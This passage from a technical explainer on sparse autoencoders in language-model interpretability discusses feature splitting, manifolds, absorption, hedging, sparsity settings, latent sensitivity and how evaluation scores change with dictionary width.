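Splitting can also happen without any hierarchy. A single direction and a strength along it don't describe the days of the week well, since Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, and models tend to arrange the days in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such curved shapes, which they call manifolds, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position of "Wednesday" towards that of "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed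 smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

A circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular axes describe it completely. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs four of them to represent both directions of each axis. Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, but adding more still lowers the L1 penalty. If N decoder directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each point needs at most the two nearest latents, and the average penalty is tan(π/N) ÷ (π/N). This is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The average approaches 1 without reaching it, so another latent always lowers the penalty slightly.

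Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. As the dictionaries grew, each latent covered a shorter arc of the circle, a pattern researchers call tiling. The loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents.

### How the number of latents grows with dimension

The number of latents that a feature can take up rises steeply with its dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature with d dimensions whose activations all have length t. They ask how many decoder directions, N, are needed to reconstruct every such activation to within an error ε, if at most k of them can be used at once. For k smaller than d, the answer is at least

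N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on t or ε.

The activations form the surface of a sphere, which has d − 1 dimensions. When k = 1, each direction covers only a small patch of this surface, with a width proportional to ε/t, so covering all of it takes on the order of (t/ε)^(d−1) directions. If the error must be at most a tenth of the activation's length, and we leave out C, this gives 10 directions for a two-dimensional feature, 100 for a three-dimensional one and 100,000 for a six-dimensional one.

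The number of latents needed falls quickly as more are allowed to be active at once. For the six-dimensional feature, it falls to 100 with two active at a time and 10 with three. With six active at a time, six latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, or 12 if activations can't be negative.

Ordinary SAEs have dozens of latents active on each token, so they could use six for one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi show why an L1 penalty discourages this. Suppose the dictionary has the right d perpendicular directions. The penalty shrinks the activation along each by λ/2, which leaves an error of that size along each direction. The combined error has length (λ/2)√d, which exceeds the stopping bound of λ/2 whenever d is at least 2, so adding a latent that points between the existing ones lowers the loss. Repeating the argument leads to the k = 1 case, with about (t/λ)^(d−1) latents for one feature.

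The proof establishes that the compact solution is not the best one for this loss, but it is less informative about what training produces. It treats one feature in isolation, assumes that the feature's activations are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed radius, and uses the ideal latent activations for every input instead of computing them with an encoder. In a real dictionary, many other features also compete for the latents.

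The number of latents an SAE can use on a sphere depends on whether the radius is fixed. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on spheres of fixed radius and found that for some of the higher-dimensional ones, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. They then let the length of the activations vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be present weakly or strongly. The loss then stopped improving at about 2d latents, enough to have one for each direction along each of the d axes.

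The encoder is a likely reason. A ReLU latent fires when an input's component along one direction exceeds a threshold, so long inputs activate it across a wider range of angles than short ones. A latent that fires within about 11 degrees of its direction on inputs of length 0.5 would fire within about 76 degrees on inputs of length 2, so it can't cover just one narrow segment at every length. The ranking of latents in a TopK SAE depends less on input length, so TopK SAEs may tile where ReLU SAEs do not. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not TopK.

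### When common features crowd out rare ones

Tiling would matter a great deal if it used up latents that could have gone to other features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They number the features from most to least common and assume that feature i is present on a share of inputs proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. A large α means that frequency falls off quickly, and a small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss a little even when a feature already has many.

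In the best allocation, one more latent would help every feature equally. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger has latents for about five times as many features, and the average number of latents per feature keeps rising as N grows.

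An SAE can use most of its latents to tile a single feature. In a simulation where only the most common feature had several dimensions, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to that one feature.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this situation. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions, but the experiments with varying lengths suggest that real features may stop taking up latents early. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, by how often each fires. The frequencies fell off with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they tentatively put α between 0.5 and 0.7. By their formula, however, the exponent should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. Either way, latent frequencies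 are a poor guide to feature frequencies if latents have been splitting.

A more direct check is to look for large groups of latents with almost identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one dictionary they followed up, those neighbours never fired. This is decent evidence against thousands of latents lying along a circle, but the check wouldn't reveal a feature divided among ten or twenty latents.

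### Fragments in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues looked for this milder kind of fragmentation. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and represents every point on it. In shattering, separate latents represent separate segments. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

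In an initial experiment, researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were. Dictionary size stayed fixed, so changing the sparsity alone can change how many latents a feature is spread over.

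They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. For each manifold they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, which puts these SAEs in the diluted category. The result is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so the SAEs may capture some manifolds better than it suggests.

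Features can split into odd fragments. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. The number of these latents is therefore not a count of years or of historical periods.

Latents that share a manifold do not always point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping by similarity between decoder directions failed to recover the groups, while using statistics on which latents fire together worked much better. A search for near-identical directions can therefore miss a split feature.

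Dalili and Mahdavi instead propose a subspace-aware SAE, which replaces single decoder directions with groups of directions. On each input, it keeps the groups with the largest activations, and the directions within a group do not count separately toward sparsity. They prove that, in the same idealised setting with a single feature, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group if the group has enough directions.

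In GPT-2, earlier researchers had found clusters of 9 ordinary latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. Dalili and Mahdavi found one group of six directions that responds to all of these and to seasons. It separates the four kinds of time and puts the seasons in the right cyclical order. One group can therefore cover what had seemed to be 35 latents, but it is hard to say that one is the true number of features. The group has only six dimensions, while time words need 14 to account for 90% of their variance in GPT-2's raw activations. Days and months could also reasonably count as separate features that share a group. The analyst sets the maximum group size, much as they set the dictionary size.

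### What a count of latents means

The number of latents in a dictionary can be higher or lower than the number of features. Splitting and tiling make it higher. It is lower when features are so rare that the dictionary has no latent for them, or when the SAE represents them only through combinations of latents. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many concepts a dictionary could distinguish if each corresponded to a different set of latents firing together. With 16,384 latents and at most two per concept, the limit is about 134 million. A real dictionary would use only a fraction of those combinations, but the number of latents is not an upper limit on the number of features.

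The count of 540 language-specific units for Llama 3.2 1B therefore depends on the particular SAEs and the rule for deciding which latents were language-specific. It is not a lower or upper bound on the number of language-specific features in the model.

Even within one dictionary, where the settings are the same for everything, common features tend to get more latents. In the allocation model with β = 0.05, a feature that appears ten times as often as another gets about nine times as many latents, even if the two are otherwise identical. If a dictionary has more latents for French than for Welsh, the first explanation to rule out is that its training text contained more French.

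Feature splitting can still raise the feature count when latents are weighted by how much they are used. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) derives an effective number of features from the entropy of SAE activations, a measure of how evenly activity is spread across latents. Rarely used latents add little to this number, but if one latent splits into three equally active ones, the effective number for that group rises from one to three. The paper recommends using the measure to compare networks, not as a literal count.

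Unlike counting latents, a causal test can show whether the model makes the distinctions that the latents capture. If changing each of three base64 latents affects the model's output differently, the model makes at least some of those distinctions. But each distinction need not be a separate feature. For example, the seven days of the week have different effects on the output, yet the model can represent them all with one circle.

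Another useful test is whether a count levels off as the dictionary grows. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this test to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number that fired at least once per million tokens rose almost proportionally. Further checks indicated that the extra latents were splitting existing features rather than representing new ones. In VPD, which decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, the number of active components levelled off at 6,500 to 7,000 regardless of how many were available.

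That makes the VPD count more informative than the transcoder count, because the analyst's choice of capacity no longer determines it. But VPD counts components of the model's weights rather than features, and the total depends on how often a component must fire to be included. A method's built-in biases can also produce a stable number, so the best support for a count of 6,500 to 7,000 would be a similar number from a method that works differently.

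## Latents that miss cases or mix concepts

Dictionary size affects how many latents a concept gets and how well each latent fits its label. Latents in a large dictionary tend to miss some of the cases their labels cover, while those in a small one tend to mix in parts of other concepts.

### A latent that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name a word's first letter, and read the residual stream at that word. They compared two ways of detecting the letter, using either the latent that best matched it or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe also gives a direction in activation space for "starts with S".

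In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085 represents the word's first letter as well as the word itself. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085, zeroing it had no significant effect.

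They call this absorption, and compare the resulting latents to gerrymandered electoral districts. Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In one case of ordinary splitting, another SAE has separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and anyone who finds both can combine them. The exceptions to latent 6510 are scattered among latents for particular words, and can't be found by looking at the examples that activate it.

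### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption lowers the loss here for the same reason as when a "labrador" latent tilts towards "dog". Chanin and colleagues give a proof that also covers the encoder. Let u be the model's direction for "starts with S" and v its direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The activation is u + v for "short" and u for other words starting with S. Now consider a family of SAEs that differ only in a number δ between 0 and 1:

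| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | u − δv | u |
| "Short" latent | v | v + δu |

On other S words, the first latent has activation 1 and the second has activation 0, which gives the correct reconstruction, u. On "short", the first latent has activation 1 − δ and the second has activation 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

which is correct for every δ. But the total activation on "short" is 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when δ = 1 and the "starts with S" latent is silent.

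This proof assumes the second decoder direction can grow longer, which training methods usually prevent. If its length is fixed at one, absorption still lowers the loss, but by less.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still improves their reconstruction by freeing one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a small artificial test of BatchTopK, a variant that applies the k limit across a batch of inputs.

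A general latent can also activate weakly instead of failing to activate. In another artificial test, the researchers held the specific feature at strength 1 and varied the strength of the general feature. The general latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9 and zero at 0.75. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports both weakened and missing activations in SAEs trained on visual data. An analyst who ignores weak activations would count many of the weakened cases as misses.

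### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. Start with the best one, and keep adding latents as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, as with the two "L" latents, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
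3. For each word, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 greater than the next largest.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The exact thresholds matter little in a clear case such as "short", because the absorbing latent had an effect above 6 and every other latent had an effect below 0.5.

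The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small models from Alibaba and Meta. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The argument from the loss makes the trend with width credible, but this comparison covers only two sizes and one spelling task. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it misses words where several latents absorb the feature together or the general latent still fires weakly. Missing the weak cases may exaggerate the trend with L0, because a general latent that fires weakly in a dense dictionary might not fire at all in a sparser one, where the absorption would then be counted. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention moves the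 letter to the position where the model will answer, so changing latents at the original word no longer has much effect.

At low L0, the letter latents had high specificity but low sensitivity, and at high L0 the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. No SAE matched the probe at any setting.

### How a small dictionary mixes concepts

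Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces hedging to the reconstruction error.

Suppose the dictionary in the previous section's example of dogs and labradors has room for only one latent, 30% of inputs contain a dog of another breed, with activation u, and 10% contain a labrador, with activation u + v. A latent pointing along u reconstructs the other dogs perfectly but misses v on every labrador, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the encoder and decoder share a direction and there are no offsets, the best direction is about u + 0.3v, which lowers the error to 0.07. This latent wrongly adds a little of v to its reconstruction of every other dog, but because errors are squared, many small errors add less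 to the average than a few large ones. If labradors are instead 30% of inputs and other dogs 10%, the best direction is about u + 0.85v.

In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two artificial features, changing only how the features occurred together:

| Relation between the features | What the latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty prevent mixing? |
|---|---|---|
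| Independent | The first feature | No mixing to prevent |
| The second occurs only with the first | The first plus some of the second | No |
| Positively correlated | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second | No |

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in the two correlated cases. If the features form a strict hierarchy, however, absorption occurs once both have latents. So a hierarchical pair can produce hedging in a small dictionary and absorption in a larger one. Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, as almost any two in a language model will be to some degree.

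To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for equally long without adding latents. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. Their score is the average shift of the old latents along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions.

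On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging score was much higher in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Part of this decline probably comes from how the score works. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, and most latents in the larger dictionary are unrelated to any of the added ones. The result is therefore good evidence that hedging persists at large sizes, but weaker evidence of how quickly it declines.

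In one case, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheets (CSS) in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to stylesheets. The examples that activate the "rel" latent would not have revealed that its decoder direction also contained part of the stylesheet direction.

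Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but make hedging worse.

### When too few latents can be active

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data made from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

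When only five latents can be active at once, each one reconstructs more by including parts of features that usually occur with its own and negative amounts of features that rarely do. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature.

The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five at a time, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller test with two features present on average, an L0 only slightly lower, at 1.8, was enough to move an SAE away from the correct answer it started from.

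The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average, though some hedging remained. Comparing dictionary sizes at a fixed L0 may therefore mean comparing one dictionary near its best L0 with another far from it.

The earlier hedging score showed only a small effect of L0, but it would probably miss this kind of mixing. Adding latents to a BatchTopK SAE does not let more of them fire on each input, so the pressure to mix features remains.

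Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features become more alike. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

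The evidence that very low L0 causes mixing is strong, but the evidence that 200 is the correct value is weaker. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend this measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. A single L0 also may not suit every feature in a dictionary. The letter latents worked best at an L0 between 25 and 100, and the best value differed by letter, with the rare "z" doing best at the lowest L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

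Better tuning may not fix these problems. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial data with 16,384 known features, including hierarchical and correlated ones. None recovered the features perfectly at any L0 from 15 to 45. The data were sums of sparse directions, as SAEs assume, so real activations are unlikely to be easier to decompose.

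### Do latents fire on text like their own examples?

The letter task requires a concept that people can define in advance. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this requirement by starting from the latent. They take 15 short snippets that activate it and ask a language model to write 10 new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They do not use a label, so a bad label cannot lower the score.

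They first studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or below. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence that a latent fires reliably.

To check whether the language model's texts matched a latent's real examples, people compared the examples with 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent. They rated 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% for real activating texts, and only one unrelated. However, three of eight well-labelled latents with zero sensitivity may have failed because of the test itself, since the generated texts put the key words at the very start, with no context before them.

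Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 across SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 across those with a million. Among SAEs of the same size, sensitivity was higher when L0 was higher.

These averages leave out many latents. The study kept a latent only if it fired on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens. This excluded 51% of latents in the smallest dictionary and 79% in the largest, so the comparison is between about half of one dictionary and a fifth of the other.

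The filter probably makes the decline look smaller than it is. If the excluded latents had an average sensitivity of 0.5 at both sizes, the average for all latents would be about 0.71 in the smaller dictionary and 0.58 in the larger, a gap of 0.13 instead of 0.07. The trend would reverse only if the excluded latents were considerably more sensitive in the larger dictionary, for example above 0.67 compared with 0.5 in the smaller. This is possible, because a latent can fail the filter just by needing more context than the short snippets provide. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with other cutoffs and after adjusting for how often latents fire.

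They also report that sensitivity declines with width across seven SAE variants with up to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, another small language model. But the appendix lists average sensitivities after filtering of between 0.978 and 0.987 at every size, which would leave almost no decline. These numbers may instead be the rates at which latents fired on their own shortened examples, since latents selected for a rate of at least 90% would average about that much. The Gemma Scope result is the stronger evidence until this is clarified.

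Absorption would produce a decline like this, but so would a latent that makes a finer distinction than its examples suggest. For example, a latent might fire on watermelons in recipes but not in news stories. If most of its examples are recipes, a language model might write a news story about watermelons and a human judge might accept it. The latent would then get a low score for being narrow, even if it fired reliably on watermelons in recipes.

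### What a silent latent shows

How reliably a latent's failure to fire indicates that a concept is absent depends on the latent's sensitivity and on how common the concept is. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of documents that contain a concept and 1% of those that don't. If 10% of all documents contain the concept, so do about 2% of the documents where the latent doesn't fire. If half of all documents contain the concept, that figure rises to 17%.

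This calculation is reliable only for documents like those used to measure the sensitivity. Absorption causes systematic misses, so latent 6510 could detect nearly every S word in a test and still miss "short" every time. Similarly, a "deception" latent could have high average sensitivity and still miss the one kind of deception that matters to someone monitoring a model, if a more specific latent has absorbed that kind.

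An inactive latent is even weaker evidence that the model does not represent a concept. The model represented the first letter of "short" and used it to answer, even though the latent for that letter was inactive. Training a linear probe on labelled examples is a better test. If the probe detects the concept where the latent is inactive, the model's activations contain the information. If the probe also fails, the concept is more likely to be absent, though the model could still represent it in a form the probe cannot read.

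A label most reliably describes what is usually present when a latent fires strongly, because people and language models write labels from such cases. Using the latent as a detector requires a separate test of its sensitivity, on examples chosen without looking at its activations, and using the label to describe what the latent adds to the model's activations requires a test of the latent's decoder direction. For example, an analyst reading the top examples for the "short" and "rel" latents would probably label them "short" and "rel", but the first adds "starts with S" and the second added some "stylesheet".

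A high automated label score does not replace these tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the usual label test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and got an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The average is repeatable, but that doesn't show that any particular label is right. Chanin could check some other SAE measures against artificial data with known features, but not label scores, which need real text.

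A label that passes these tests has been checked only for one latent in one dictionary. A "starts with S" latent in a larger or sparser SAE could have different exceptions, so an analyst who switches dictionaries needs to test the label again.

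## What a larger dictionary adds

People train larger dictionaries mainly to find latents for concepts that smaller ones miss, and larger dictionaries do cover rarer concepts. It is less clear whether they are also more useful for studying a model, because some scores improve with width while others get worse.

### Rare concepts

The best-known evidence on coverage dates from 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Many of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens:

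| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. They repeated this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

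Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, the chance of finding a concept's latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

Suppose a chess opening, the Grünfeld Defence, comes up once in 8 million tokens. The frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a latent is near once in 1 million tokens for the smallest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one and once in 12 million for the largest. So the largest dictionary would probably have a latent for the opening, and the other two probably wouldn't. A dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to have one for an opening that came up once in a billion tokens.

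Frequency matters because training minimises the average loss. Suppose a Grünfeld latent would lower the loss by 10 on each token where the opening appears, which is one token in 8,000,000. The average reduction is 10 ÷ 8,000,000, or 0.00000125. Suppose also that splitting an existing latent, which fires on one token in 10,000, would lower the loss by 0.05 each time. The average reduction is then 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000005. This is four times as large, so training uses the spare latent for the split.

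A larger dictionary divides old concepts more finely and adds new ones. A single "San Francisco" latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two cases by moving latents between dictionaries, a method called stitching.

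The frequency result is ambiguous because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own. A rare concept might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because Claude never learned it well. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary, so those gaps were in the dictionary rather than in Claude's knowledge.

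Claude may also represent some boroughs through combinations of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, even if no latent represents the city alone.

Adding latents does not help if the training text is too short. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to the number of concepts. In 500 million tokens, the Grünfeld Defence would appear about 60 times, and the once-in-a-billion opening would more likely than not be missing. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, with their methods would take more computation than training Claude took.

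### What the reconstruction leaves out

Each of these dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance is a poor measure of how many concepts are missing.

Rare concepts hardly affect the share of variance a dictionary explains. Suppose a dictionary lacks latents for a million concepts, each of which appears once in 8 million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it appears. Together, the missing concepts account for only 1.25% of the total variance, so a dictionary that explains 98% of the variance could still lack all of them.

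Some of the error also comes from the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, rather than from missing concepts. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms SAEs whatever their size. Their penalty weight was 5, which lowers each active latent's contribution by 2.5 if the decoder directions are perpendicular. With 300 latents active, roughly the highest average among these dictionaries, the squared error from shrinkage is 300 × 2.5², or 1,875. They scaled the activations so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which Anthropic has not published. If it were 8,192, the error from shrinkage would be about 23% of the average squared length. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be quite different because real decoder directions overlap.

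The error can also contain information that the model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found a hint of this in RAVEL, a test that edits one fact about a city while trying to preserve others. An analyst might copy latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. When the researchers added the original reconstruction error back after the edit, the score often fell by about 0.02. A likely reason is that the error still carried information about the original city.

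A smaller error doesn't guarantee better latents either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a Matching Pursuit SAE on their artificial data. This design selects latents one at a time, each to fit the remaining error. It explained more variance than the other designs, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but made its latents worse.

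### How scores change with width

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported that larger dictionaries were generally better. Karvonen and colleagues used a wider set of tests and got more mixed results. They trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents.

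| Measure | What it tests | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations | Better |
| Label score | Whether a label predicts where a latent fires | Better |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss cases that other latents have taken over | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
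| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected | Worse in Gemma Scope |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a concept | Little difference |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else | Varies more by layer, with scores near zero at the last layer tested for every width |

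Splitting could lower a dictionary's score on the SCR test. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then zero the 20 latents most linked to gender and check whether the classifier improves on balanced data. If a small dictionary spreads gender over 10 latents and a large one spreads it over 40, zeroing 20 removes all of it from the small dictionary but only part of it from the large one. However, most designs still did worse at the larger size when Karvonen and colleagues zeroed up to 500 latents, so the limit of 20 is probably not the whole explanation.

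The SCR and TPP results are weak evidence that larger dictionaries are worse, because a low score doesn't reliably indicate a bad dictionary. Chanin found that both scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and the standard TPP score barely correlated with how well latents matched the true features.

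The absorption result is stronger. Absorption worsens with width under both the original measure and the revised one used by Karvonen and colleagues, which also catches weak and shared absorption. But they trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones had less text per latent, and too little training could explain some of their disadvantage.

### Why label scores can improve as absorption worsens

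A latent that responds only to labradors is easier to describe than one that responds to many kinds of animal, so splitting tends to raise label scores. The test is also unlikely to detect when a latent fails to fire on something its label covers. SAEBench gives the scoring model 14 snippets for each latent, 4 that activate it and 10 chosen at random. If a latent labeled "dogs" never fires on labradors, the label leads to a wrong prediction only when a random snippet mentions a labrador, and very few do. Absorption can therefore get much worse with almost no effect on the label score.

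The average can also rise without any improvement in the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that most measures weight all latents equally, though a few account for a large share of the activation. Across dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. The latents with the largest shares tended to be less interpretable and more redundant.

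Suppose a dictionary has 100 broad latents with a label score of 0.6 and 900 narrow ones with a score of 0.9, for an average of 0.87. Adding 9,000 narrow latents with a score of 0.9 raises the average to 0.897. The broad latents are no easier to interpret, and they may still dominate the description of a typical input.

Zhang and Wang describe the choice of width in terms of an ideal number of concepts for a layer. In their account, a dictionary with fewer latents than this must omit or mix concepts, while one with more must have dead or redundant latents. This account is useful, but a real dictionary can have both problems at once. The largest Claude dictionary had about 22 million dead latents and still lacked latents for many London boroughs. Dead latents therefore don't show that no concepts are left to find, since training may only have failed to use them.

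### Classifying text with latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks that involved classifying text from a model's activations, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. SAE width made relatively little difference on Gemma 2 9B, while a higher L0 and more latents per classifier both helped.

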